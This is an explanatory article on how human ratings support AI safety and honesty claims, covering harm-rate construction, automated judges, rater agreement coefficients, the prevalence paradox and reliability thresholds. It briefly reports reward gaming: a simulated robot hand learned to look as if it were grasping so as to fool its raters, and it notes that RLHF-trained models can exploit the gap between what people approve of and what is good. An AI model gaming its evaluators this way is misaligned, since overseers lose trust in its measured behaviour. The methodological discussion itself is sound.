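# Reporting standards for human judgments in AI alignment evaluations

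## How human judgments support safety and honesty claims

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of its evidence comes from people reading text. When a developer claims that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests or does not mislead its users, the support is often a sample of answers that people read and labelled. In other cases, a program labelled the answers and people checked the program. These people are called *raters* ("annotators" or "labelers" in many papers), and each thing they judge is an *item*, which can be one answer, a pair of answers to compare, or a record of what an AI agent did.

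### Three uses of ratings

Some ratings serve as training data. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow requests. Raters then choose between answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from this *preference data* to predict what people will prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now used alongside training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. A model trained this way may learn the raters' mistakes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward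 model learns what people approve of, and that a language model can exploit the difference between what people approve of and what is good.

Ratings can also measure a finished system directly. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) did this for Appen, a company that sells annotation, in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Twenty-six red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model) wrote 726 prompts, and eight commercial models answered them. Raters then gave the answers 82,256 harm scores on a five-point scale.

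That is expensive, so many researchers let an *automated judge*, usually another language model, label most of the answers and use people to check a sample. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the judge with two people on 1,050 answers, then relied on the judge for about 42,000. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual raters covered a 5 percent sample. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed research on long-form text generation to see how often people and an automated judge rated the same qualities. At one yearly conference, this happened in 4 percent of papers in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. A mistake in the human sample matters more than the sample's size suggests, because researchers use the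 sample to decide whether to trust the judge on everything else.

### From an item to a percentage

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that model B gives fewer harmful answers than model A. The developer put the same 500 requests to both models, and three raters scored each of the 1,000 answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). An answer counted as harmful if at least two raters gave it 3 or more. Model A had 60 such answers and model B had 40, but the developer's announcement includes only the rates, 12 percent for model A and 8 percent for model B.

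In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security vendor APIsec, Kaur (2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers tried to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Each alternative below changes one such choice and keeps models A and B the same.

Which model appears safer can depend on the mix of requests in the evaluation. Suppose 400 requests ask outright for something dangerous and 100 ask for it within a story. Model A fails on 50 of the outright requests and 10 of the story requests, or 12 percent overall, while model B fails on 10 and 30, or 8 percent overall. With 250 requests of each type, the same failure rates on each type would give overall rates of about 11 percent for A and 16 percent for B.

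Published prompt sets can also include prompts that don't test what they are meant to test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten "harmful" prompts from an earlier study that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case. They also re-examined a comparison of two attack methods with published success rates of 31 and 89 percent. The first method was scored on a single answer per request, and the second on the best of 392. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each try has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

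The developer's instructions have to tell the raters what "harmful" means. They turn the *construct*, the property that the ratings should capture, into criteria that raters can apply to a text. Suppose 30 of model B's answers comply with a dangerous request but give steps that would never work. If the raters judge whether an answer would help someone do harm, those 30 count as harmless, and model B has 40 harmful answers to model A's 60. If they judge whether the model complied, model B has 70 and looks worse than model A.

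*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate phones. Raters had a separate label for incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions, so that incompetence would not be counted as safety. Such care seems unusual. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of this kind seldom define the behaviour they count as a failure. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that the choice of instructions in RLHF was arbitrary and that they knew of no public research on its effects.

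Two raters for Mishra and colleagues read the same 1,050 answers and gave the same label to 92.57 percent of them. One marked 161 answers (15.3 percent) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8 percent), a wider gap than the one between models A and B. If a strict rater had read model A's answers and a lenient one model B's, the reported difference between the models could have come entirely from the raters, and could even have hidden a difference in the opposite direction.

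*Reliability* is the degree to which ratings would be the same with other raters, or with the same raters on another occasion. Developers can protect a comparison against differences in how harshly raters score. Ford and colleagues hid the models' identities and included each rater's severity in their statistical model. The effects of recruitment are harder to correct for afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its early RLHF work, selected raters who agreed with the researchers' own judgments. High agreement among raters selected this way is weak evidence of how other people would judge the same outputs.

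Researchers must convert scores from 1 to 5 into a yes or no before they can report a percentage of harmful answers, and their choice of cut-off can change which model looks worse. Suppose model B rarely gives seriously harmful answers but often gives mildly harmful ones. With a cut-off of 3, model A might have 60 harmful answers and model B 40, but with a cut-off of 2, the counts might be 80 and 110.

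Ford and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing successful attacks by all attacks, but their formula doesn't specify which scores on their scale count as a success. They report GPT-4o's rate on text-only prompts as 0.043 in the main text and 0.30 in the appendix. Both sections give about 0.26 for its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5's rate is therefore about six times GPT-4o's according to the main text, but slightly lower according to the appendix. Their summary reports a small decrease, consistent with the appendix. The discrepancy in GPT-4o's rate could come from using different cut-offs or from a simple error.

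Answers without a usable label can also change results unnoticed. Mishra and colleagues dropped 56 of 42,000 answers because their automated judge gave no clear verdict. That is a small share, but two of their seven models differed by only about a dozen harmful answers, with harm rates of 1.5 and 1.7 percent on roughly 6,000 answers each.

**Aggregation** turns several ratings of an item into one label, by majority vote, averaging or discussion. The developer of A and B used a majority vote, which counted 60 harmful answers from model A and 40 from model B. If a lone rater objected to 10 further answers from A and 50 from B, a rule that counts an answer as harmful when *anyone* objects would give 70 for A and 90 for B. That rule might be better for a product that children use.

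In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three people judged whether attacks had succeeded in 50 answers from one model. The attack success rate ranged from 76 to 82 percent across the three people, and was 80 percent by majority vote and 72 percent according to the automated judge. The highest and lowest human counts differed by only three answers, a gap that could easily reverse a small difference between models but not a large one.

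Some teams resolve disagreements between raters by *adjudication*, in which the raters discuss the item or another person decides. A senior reviewer decided for *IndicSafe*. A third expert decided for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, and the researchers computed agreement from the independent labels before adjudication. The order matters because raters who have discussed an item and settled on a common label will agree perfectly. An adjudicator who knows which model wrote an answer can also bias every close case in the same direction.

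*Prevalence* is the share of items that fall in a category. Suppose a developer sends the same 500 requests to two models. Model A refuses 100 and gives 60 harmful answers, while model B refuses 300 and gives 40 harmful answers. The prevalence of harm across all requests is 12 percent for A and 8 percent for B, but across answered requests it is 15 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Both calculations are correct. Readers need the first to judge how much harm the system produces, and the second to judge how far to trust an answer it gives. Ford and colleagues met this problem with Anthropic's Claude models, which had the lowest harm scores and also the most refusals. Refusals were placed in the lowest category of the harm scale, and the researchers warn against reading the scores without considering refusals.

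### Why agreement is not enough

*Validity* is the degree to which ratings measure the construct they are supposed to measure. Raters can be perfectly reliable even when their ratings are not valid. Suppose model B recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Three raters who know no chemistry read a polite, well-organised household tip, and all three wrongly score it 1. Other raters with the same background would probably do the same.

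Human raters have been fooled in practice. Casper and colleagues describe a project in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping, and the raters could not tell the difference. In another study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Honesty claims are especially vulnerable to such mistakes because a confident false statement reads much like a confident true one. Even a rater who spots the falsehood cannot tell from the text alone whether the model was mistaken or deceptive.

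Errors of this sort do not have to cancel out when two models face the same raters. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. In the simplest case, with one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

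The judge can be a person or a program. In one example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rate of harmful answers is 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. On the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the judge is equally accurate on both systems and still claim a safety difference that does not exist.

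When harmful answers are rare, percent agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are. Mishra and colleagues' counts imply that both raters marked 93 answers as harmful and that only one rater marked another 78 as harmful. Most of the 92.57 percent agreement comes from answers that both raters marked harmless. Because of this problem, researchers also report agreement coefficients, which compare observed agreement with an estimate of chance agreement.

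Raters can disagree without either of them making a mistake. Suppose a user asks how to find a former partner's current address, and model A explains how to search public records. One rater thinks of stalking and gives the answer a 4. Another thinks of unpaid child support and gives it a 1. Both read the answer carefully and followed the instructions, which did not say what kind of user to imagine. A third rater's vote would produce a label without revealing any fact that the first two missed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, raises the concern that averaging presents a value judgment as a fact. It also acknowledges that with three raters per post, a two-to-one split may just be one person misreading.

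*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proposes scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against the majority label. Treating disagreement as noise makes sense if there is one true answer, as there is for the cleaning products but may not be for the address. If a paper gives only the majority label, readers can't tell which case applies.

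### Sound practice and reported practice

If the developer of models A and B publishes a full paper without reporting whether the raters knew which model had written each answer, readers can't conclude that the raters knew. They may have been blind to the models even though the paper doesn't report it. A paper can also report blinding in too little detail for a reader to judge it. The words "blind rating", for example, don't specify what the raters could not see. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* gives a better description, reporting that the researchers hid the model's identity, the reference label, the automated score and the other expert's judgment.

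Audits of published papers mostly check only what the papers report. Mei and colleagues, for example, gave a paper credit for *any* information on a point and chose not to judge whether it was sufficient.

Medicine has better evidence on how much reporting can differ from practice. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared the papers from 56 cancer trials with the trials' original protocols. Every trial had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get, but only about four in ten papers reported this. Researchers had calculated a sample size in advance for 76 percent of the trials, but only 16 percent of the papers gave the calculation. These trials all came from one well-organised research group with strict internal review, so the result probably makes trial methods look better than they usually are.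 Soares and colleagues also cite a study of 63 breast cancer trials, which concluded that faulty reports did reflect faulty methods. If a paper doesn't mention blinding, the work may still have been sound, but the reader has no reason to accept that model B is safer, and the sensible next step is to ask the authors.

A paper's name for its method can also be misleading. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2009) reports telephone interviews with authors about 2,235 trials described as randomised. Only 207 of the trials had used an accepted method of randomisation. Of the remaining authors, 1,913 had not properly understood randomisation, and 115 had understood it but made the claim anyway. Neither medical study provides a rate that applies to AI evaluations, but the second is a good reason to want the actual instructions and individual labels, which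 readers can check, as well as the name of the method.

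## Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 responses. They agree that 20 are harmful and 920 are harmless. They disagree on the other 60, of which each rater calls 30 harmful.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters gave the same label to 940 responses, so their *percent agreement* is 94 percent. A paper could also correctly report their agreement as 0.37, 0.88 or 0.93, using three different agreement coefficients. The values differ because each coefficient is based on a different assumption about how often two raters would agree by chance.

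### Correcting for chance

Two raters who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree about half the time. Agreement by chance is far higher when one label is much more common than the other. The survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a case in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will both choose the common label on 90.25 percent of items and both choose the rare one on 0.25 percent. Their expected agreement is therefore 90.5 percent, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

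Most coefficients correct for this in the same way. Observed agreement minus chance agreement is what the raters achieved beyond chance, and 1 minus chance agreement is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. The coefficient is the ratio:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 if the raters agree on everything, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and less than 0 if they agree less often than that. Researchers can count observed agreement, but they must calculate chance agreement from a model of how the raters would behave if their labels were unrelated to the items. Each coefficient uses its own model.

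*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, is for two raters who put each item into one of several unordered categories. Cohen assumed that each rater would go on using each label as often as they really did, but at random. If the raters call shares p₁ and p₂ of the responses harmful, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Each rater in the example labels 5 percent of responses harmful, so chance agreement is 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.94, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

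*Scott's pi* is five years older than kappa. It uses the average of the two raters' rates, p, for both raters, so chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Pi equals kappa when the two raters have the same rates, as they do here, and is otherwise lower, usually only slightly. Even for Mishra and colleagues' two raters, who differed noticeably in strictness, kappa is 0.664 and pi is 0.662.

The choice between pi and kappa still depends on the question being asked. Researchers often have two raters label a small shared sample and then give each remaining item to a single rater. Readers then need to know how much the labels depend on who rated each item, and a difference in strictness between raters is part of the problem. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pi or a close relative here, because kappa moves some of that difference into its estimate of chance agreement. They see a use for kappa in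 judging how far to trust labels on which two raters agree. For example, if one analyst usually says "buy" and another usually says "sell", they will rarely agree, but an investor has more reason to trust their shared advice than the same advice from two optimists.

*PABAK*, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5 for two categories, regardless of how the raters used them. The formula then reduces to 2 × observed agreement − 1, which is 0.88 in the example, so PABAK is just percent agreement on a different scale. It is also called S, the G-index and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. In its general form, chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories. Scott objected in 1955 that researchers could raise the result by adding categories nobody would use. If the two raters had been offered five labels but still used only two, their coefficient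 would rise from 0.88 to 0.925.

The last of the four is *Gwet's AC1*, in which chance agreement for two categories is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.095 in the example, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93. Statisticians still argue over the reasoning behind the formula.

### More raters, missing ratings and graded scores

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two raters call a response harmful and a third calls it harmless, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that response is one third. Observed agreement is the average over all responses. Chance agreement is calculated from the pooled share of each label, as in Scott's pi, so Fleiss' kappa generalises pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a lot of later confusion. Cohen's kappa has its own extension to several raters,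 so reporting only "kappa" for three raters leaves it unclear which statistic was used.

Fleiss' formula requires the same number of ratings for every item. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures for language data, lists *Krippendorff's alpha* as an option when some ratings are missing, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose it as the standard measure for all such work. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

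alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole pool without regard to the item. For two raters with yes-or-no labels and nothing missing, this comes to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of ratings, d the number of items on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ the number of ratings with each label. The example has 2,000 ratings, 60 disagreements, 1,900 "harmless" labels and 100 "harmful" ones, and alpha is 0.37.

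With unordered categories, alpha is almost the same as pi or Fleiss' kappa. It differs by a correction for small samples, which disappears as the number of ratings grows. In Krippendorff's shortest example, two observers agree on six of ten items, alpha is 0.095, and pi is 0.048. For two raters with complete data, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James calls them equivalent. Kappa for the same ten items is 0.091, and the gap can grow when the raters differ in strictness.

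Alpha can handle missing ratings because it is computed from pairs of ratings. An item with m ratings contributes every possible pair, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that no rating counts more than once. An item with only one rating forms no pairs and is excluded. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing, and 40 of the remaining 41 can still be used. Large evaluations often need this because few raters see every response.

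Alpha also requires a *distance function*, a rule for how far apart two ratings are. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Krippendorff applied four distance functions to the same 40 ratings and got an alpha of 0.74 when he treated the values as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks, 0.85 as evenly spaced scores, and 0.80 as quantities with a true zero.

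The version of alpha for ranks can weight disagreements about harm scores in unexpected ways. It measures the distance between two ranks by how many ratings lie between them, including half of the ratings at each end. If 1,000 ratings on a five-point scale consist of 900 ones, 40 twos, 30 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts 74 percent as much as one between 1 and 5. With squared differences between the scores, it counts 6 percent as much. Researchers have to decide whether confusing "harmless" with "slightly harmful" is a serious error or a trivial one, and readers can't tell what they decided if the report says only "alpha".

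*Weighted kappa*, which Cohen introduced in 1968 as an extension of kappa, is for two raters and ordered categories. It gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2, and with quadratic weights it counts sixteen times as much. Weighting may have only a small effect. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters sort 100 utterances into three categories, and halving the weight of the less serious confusions raises kappa only from 0.80 to 0.82.

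For numerical scores, many researchers use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. James describes six common versions. They differ in whether each item has its own set of raters, whether the raters are a sample from a larger population or the only ones of interest, and whether the ICC applies to one rater's score or to the average of several, which is more reliable.

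The consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation can differ when one rater is stricter than another. Suppose a lenient rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for harm, and a strict rater scores the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, so it gives a perfect 1, as would an ordinary correlation. The absolute-agreement version gives 0.77. If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful, the lenient rater finds two harmful answers and the strict rater finds three. A paper that reports a harm rate therefore needs the absolute-agreement version, since the rate depends on how strict the rater is.

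Some evaluations let raters tick any number of harm types for one response. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that percent agreement on such lists can rise just because the list is long. They give the example of an ambiguous drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Raters may disagree about which it is, but they all agree that it is not a horse, a cat or a goat, and every irrelevant animal on the list adds another agreement. Shared blanks can be informative, as when an engineer leaves most boxes empty on an aircraft inspection form after checking each part and finding nothing wrong. Blanks from harm raters are informative in this way only if the raters considered every type on the list. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at prevalence and agreement for each label separately.

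| Coefficient | Data it suits | Raters | Chance agreement for two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, no gaps | Two | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Scott's pi | Unordered categories, no gaps | Two | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories, equal number of ratings per item | Three or more | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or scores, with or without gaps | Two or more | Nearly p² + (1 − p)² |
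| PABAK | Two categories | Two or more | 0.5 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories | Two or more | 2p(1 − p) |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories, no gaps | Two | As for Cohen's kappa, with weights |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | None; compares variances |

### The prevalence paradox

Now suppose the same two raters label another 1,000 responses. Both call 470 harmful, both call 470 harmless, and each calls 30 harmful that the other calls harmless. They again agree on 94 percent of responses, but kappa is now 0.88.

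| Measure | 5 percent called harmful | 50 percent called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "harmless" | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Statisticians call the combination of high percent agreement and low kappa the *prevalence paradox*. It arises because kappa measures the share of possible agreement beyond chance that raters achieve. Suppose two raters disagree on 60 of 1,000 responses, so they agree on 94 percent. If each calls half the responses harmful, chance agreement is 50 percent, and the raters achieve 44 of the remaining 50 percentage points, a kappa of 0.88. If each calls only 5 percent harmful, chance agreement is 90.5 percent, and they achieve 3.5 of the remaining 9.5 points, a kappa of 0.37.

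*Specific agreement*, shown in the last two rows of the table, helps explain the result. It is the share of all uses of a label that the other rater matched. In the first set of responses, the raters used "harmful" 100 times between them, and 40 of those uses matched (two for each of the 20 responses that both raters labeled "harmful"). For "harmless", 1,840 of 1,900 uses matched.

Artstein and Poesio show how closely kappa follows agreement on the rare label. Let δ be the share of items that both raters put in the rare category, and let ε be the share that only the first rater puts there, which in their simplified case equals the share that only the second rater does. Then

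kappa = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

The first fraction is the specific agreement on the rare category, and the second is tiny when the category is rare. In the example, the result is 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37. Artstein and Poesio conclude that the low value is justified. Raters can reach high agreement on lopsided data by applying the common label indiscriminately, so testing whether they can tell the categories apart requires checking whether they find the same rare cases.

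Safety claims are usually about rare cases, where high percent agreement can hide large relative differences in the reported harm rate. Suppose two raters agree on 94 percent of the responses in each of two sets. In the first set, each rater flags 5 percent of responses as harmful. A developer who counts only responses that both raters flagged would report a harm rate of 2 percent, and one who counts responses that either flagged would report 8 percent, four times as high. In the second set, each rater flags 50 percent, and the same two rules give 47 and 53 percent.

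### The dispute over AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards the paradox as a defect of kappa and pi. In one of the paper's tables, two raters classified 125 people as having or lacking a trait. Both said "yes" for 118 people, and they disagreed about the other 7. Percent agreement is 94.4 percent, but pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests.

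Gwet objects that kappa and pi treat every rating as though it could have been a guess. Gwet's model assumes that raters label an item correctly when they are certain and otherwise pick one of two labels at random, with equal probability. An agreement counts as chance agreement only if at least one rater guessed. Raters agree on half of the items where this happens, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which at least one rater guessed.

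Nobody can observe the share of responses on which at least one rater guessed, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p). The estimate is 1 when the raters use both labels equally often and approaches 0 when nearly all their labels are the same. Coin tosses would pull the labels towards an even split, so lopsided labels suggest that the raters rarely guessed. AC1 uses half of this estimate, 2p(1 − p). In the first worked example, using the estimate amounts to assuming that at least one rater guessed on 19 percent of the responses.

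Gwet's worry about kappa is justified. Suppose two raters each label 97 percent of harmful responses and 97 percent of harmless responses correctly, and their errors are independent. If half of 1,000 responses are truly harmful, their results will almost exactly match the second set, with about 471 responses that both call harmful and 29 that each flags alone. If only 20 of the 1,000 are truly harmful, their results will almost exactly match the first set, with about 20 that both call harmful and again 29 that each flags alone. Kappa falls from 0.88 to 0.37 although the raters are just as skilled as before. It would therefore be misleading to use kappa to compare these raters with a team that had worked on a set with a higher share of harmful responses.

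If 20 of the 1,000 responses are truly harmful, each rater catches about 19 of them but also flags about 29 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 60 percent of each rater's "harmful" labels are wrong. A harm rate based on one rater would be 4.9 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. Someone using the labels would get some warning of this problem from a kappa of 0.37 but none from an AC1 of 0.93.

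Gwet also ran simulations in which 95 percent of people had the trait and raters guessed on between 5 and 20 percent of cases. Kappa was on average 32 to 60 percent below the true reliability, while AC1 was never more than about 2 percent below it. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, find it unsurprising that AC1 was closer. The "true" value in those simulations comes from the same model that produced AC1, in which raters are either certain or toss a coin, while kappa estimates a different quantity.

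Their main objection is to the term 2p(1 − p). If two raters each say "harmful" at random with probability p, they *disagree* with probability 2p(1 − p), so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as harm becomes rarer, while kappa falls.

AC1 can therefore be high even when raters agree no more often than they would by chance. Two raters who each call a random 5 percent of responses harmful, without reading them, will agree 90.5 percent of the time. Their kappa is 0 and their AC1 is about 0.90. If each rater instead calls 50 of 1,000 responses harmful and they never pick the same one, they still agree on the other 900. Their AC1 is then 0.89, while their kappa is −0.05. Vach and Gerke give a similar example in which two raters agree as little as their rates of "yes" allow, and AC1 is 0.76.

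In Gwet's own table, one rater said "no" for two people and the other said "no" for five different people. This gives no evidence that the raters can identify people without the trait, so for a reader who wants to know whether they can, a coefficient near zero seems a fair description.

AC1 has spread anyway. Vach and Gerke count 3 papers citing Gwet's article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They think one case study helped, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote. In that study, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, described as "moderate" agreement, and an AC1 of 0.757, described as "substantial". Those descriptions were devised for kappa, and Vach and Gerke reject their use for AC1. They were also responding to a letter that had criticised other researchers for using kappa at all. They call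 the letter's demand an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate use.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and summarise 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers checked 100 of the summaries. They agreed on 92 percent when judging whether the harm in the summary was really in the post (kappa 0.292, AC1 0.910), and on 93 percent when judging whether the summary included the post's main harm (kappa 0.190, AC1 0.923). Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the prevalence paradox and take percent agreement and AC1 as signs of consistently strong reliability.

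Their published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the underlying counts. Both researchers judged the same 2 summaries unfaithful to the post, and they disagreed about another 8. They both judged 1 summary incomplete and disagreed about 7 others. After discussing their differences, they settled on 7 unfaithful summaries and 4 incomplete ones, so at least 5 of the 7 and 3 of the 4 had originally been flagged by only one researcher. The researchers agreed that most summaries were good, but the sample had too few bad ones to show clearly whether two people could reliably spot them.

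In the same study, kappa was exactly 0 for three types of label that the researchers checked on 8 to 14 items each. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same label, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement, whatever the other rater does. Such a zero shows that the sample had too little variety to test the raters, and it isn't evidence that they were guessing.

Menzner and Leidner suggest treating coefficients with different chance terms as measures of different things. They advise researchers to choose a main coefficient before seeing the results and to report at least one other beside it. A safety paper could then report AC1 alongside kappa or alpha. When harm is rare, AC1 on its own mostly reflects agreement about harmless responses.

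### What a paper needs to report

A paper should name the agreement coefficient it uses and the variant. "Kappa" could mean Cohen's, Fleiss' or a weighted version, and "ICC" (intraclass correlation coefficient) could mean any of six statistics. A paper that reports Krippendorff's alpha should state the distance function. Researchers should also state whether the coefficient describes the reliability of one rater's labels or of an average over several raters.

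With two raters and two categories, the full table has only four numbers, and readers can use it to calculate every coefficient for categories in this section. If a paper gives only percent agreement and a coefficient, readers may be able to reconstruct the table, as with the Reddit summaries, but rounding often makes this impossible. With more raters or categories, the best substitute is the individual ratings. Failing that, a paper should at least report how often each rater used each label. With a kappa of 0.37, raters disagree on almost a third of all responses if the prevalence is 50 percent, but far less often if it is 5 percent.

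The paper should also report agreement for each category. "When one rater labeled an item harmful, another rater agreed 40 percent of the time" is easier to understand than any coefficient, and it is what a reader of a safety claim is most likely to want to know.

Finally, a coefficient needs a confidence interval, a range of values that are plausible given the sample size. James considers the interval essential and says a p-value can't replace it. A p-value can show that raters agree more often than chance would predict, but Cohen called that trivial because researchers usually need much stronger agreement. For kappa, Gwet's article gives a formula that works in reasonably large samples. For alpha, researchers usually use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own items and seeing how much the result varies. Free software such as *krippendorffsalpha* can do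 this.

The variance formula for kappa gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.24 to 0.49 for the first worked example and 0.85 to 0.91 for the second. Both examples have 1,000 responses, but kappa in the first depends heavily on the 80 that at least one rater called harmful. Many validation samples are much smaller. With 100 responses in the same proportions as the first example, only 2 would be called harmful by both raters, and the interval would run from just below 0 to about 0.77. For very small samples, even an interval this wide may be too narrow. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items and a prevalence of 95 percent, the true variance of kappa was almost five times the average estimate, so the formula's interval would typically be less than half as wide as it should be.

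## How much reliability a claim needs

Suppose a paper reports a kappa of 0.45 between its raters, with a narrow confidence interval. Whether that is high enough depends on what the paper claims and how it uses the labels. Researchers often judge such a number against a published scale instead.

### Where the thresholds come from

The most popular scale for agreement is from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch. Agreement is "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch wanted labels for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

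Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* sets a stricter threshold, an alpha of at least 0.80, and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures began as a working rule in a 1960s study of violence on television. Krippendorff wanted a higher standard where mistakes would have serious consequences.

Intraclass correlations have their own scales, which researchers don't always quote correctly. *Reliability of a Wearable Motion Tracking System for the Clinical Evaluation*, a study of neck movement, cites a guideline by Koo and Li with cut-offs at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* cites the same guideline with cut-offs at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. A value of 0.70 falls in the second-lowest of four bands under the first set of cut-offs and in the second-highest under the other.

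Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object to any fixed threshold for reliability. Journals often expect an agreement coefficient of at least 0.6, but Wong and colleagues cite typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. They believe that rigid thresholds have discouraged people from reporting agreement at all, and they name ImageNet among the well-known image datasets that never reported it. A coefficient also depends on the skill of the raters, the clarity of the instructions, the difficulty of the items and the prevalence of each label, so a low value doesn't show which of these is the problem.

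Different claims need different amounts of reliability. If a paper claims that one particular record shows an agent deceiving its user, the label on that record has to be right. A claim about an average score can rest on much noisier labels, as long as the errors are independent across items and aren't biased in one direction. The number of items needed for a given precision is then inversely proportional to the reliability, so 2,000 items at a reliability of 0.30 give the same precision as 1,000 at 0.60. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because the same few people usually rate many items.

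### One rater or an average

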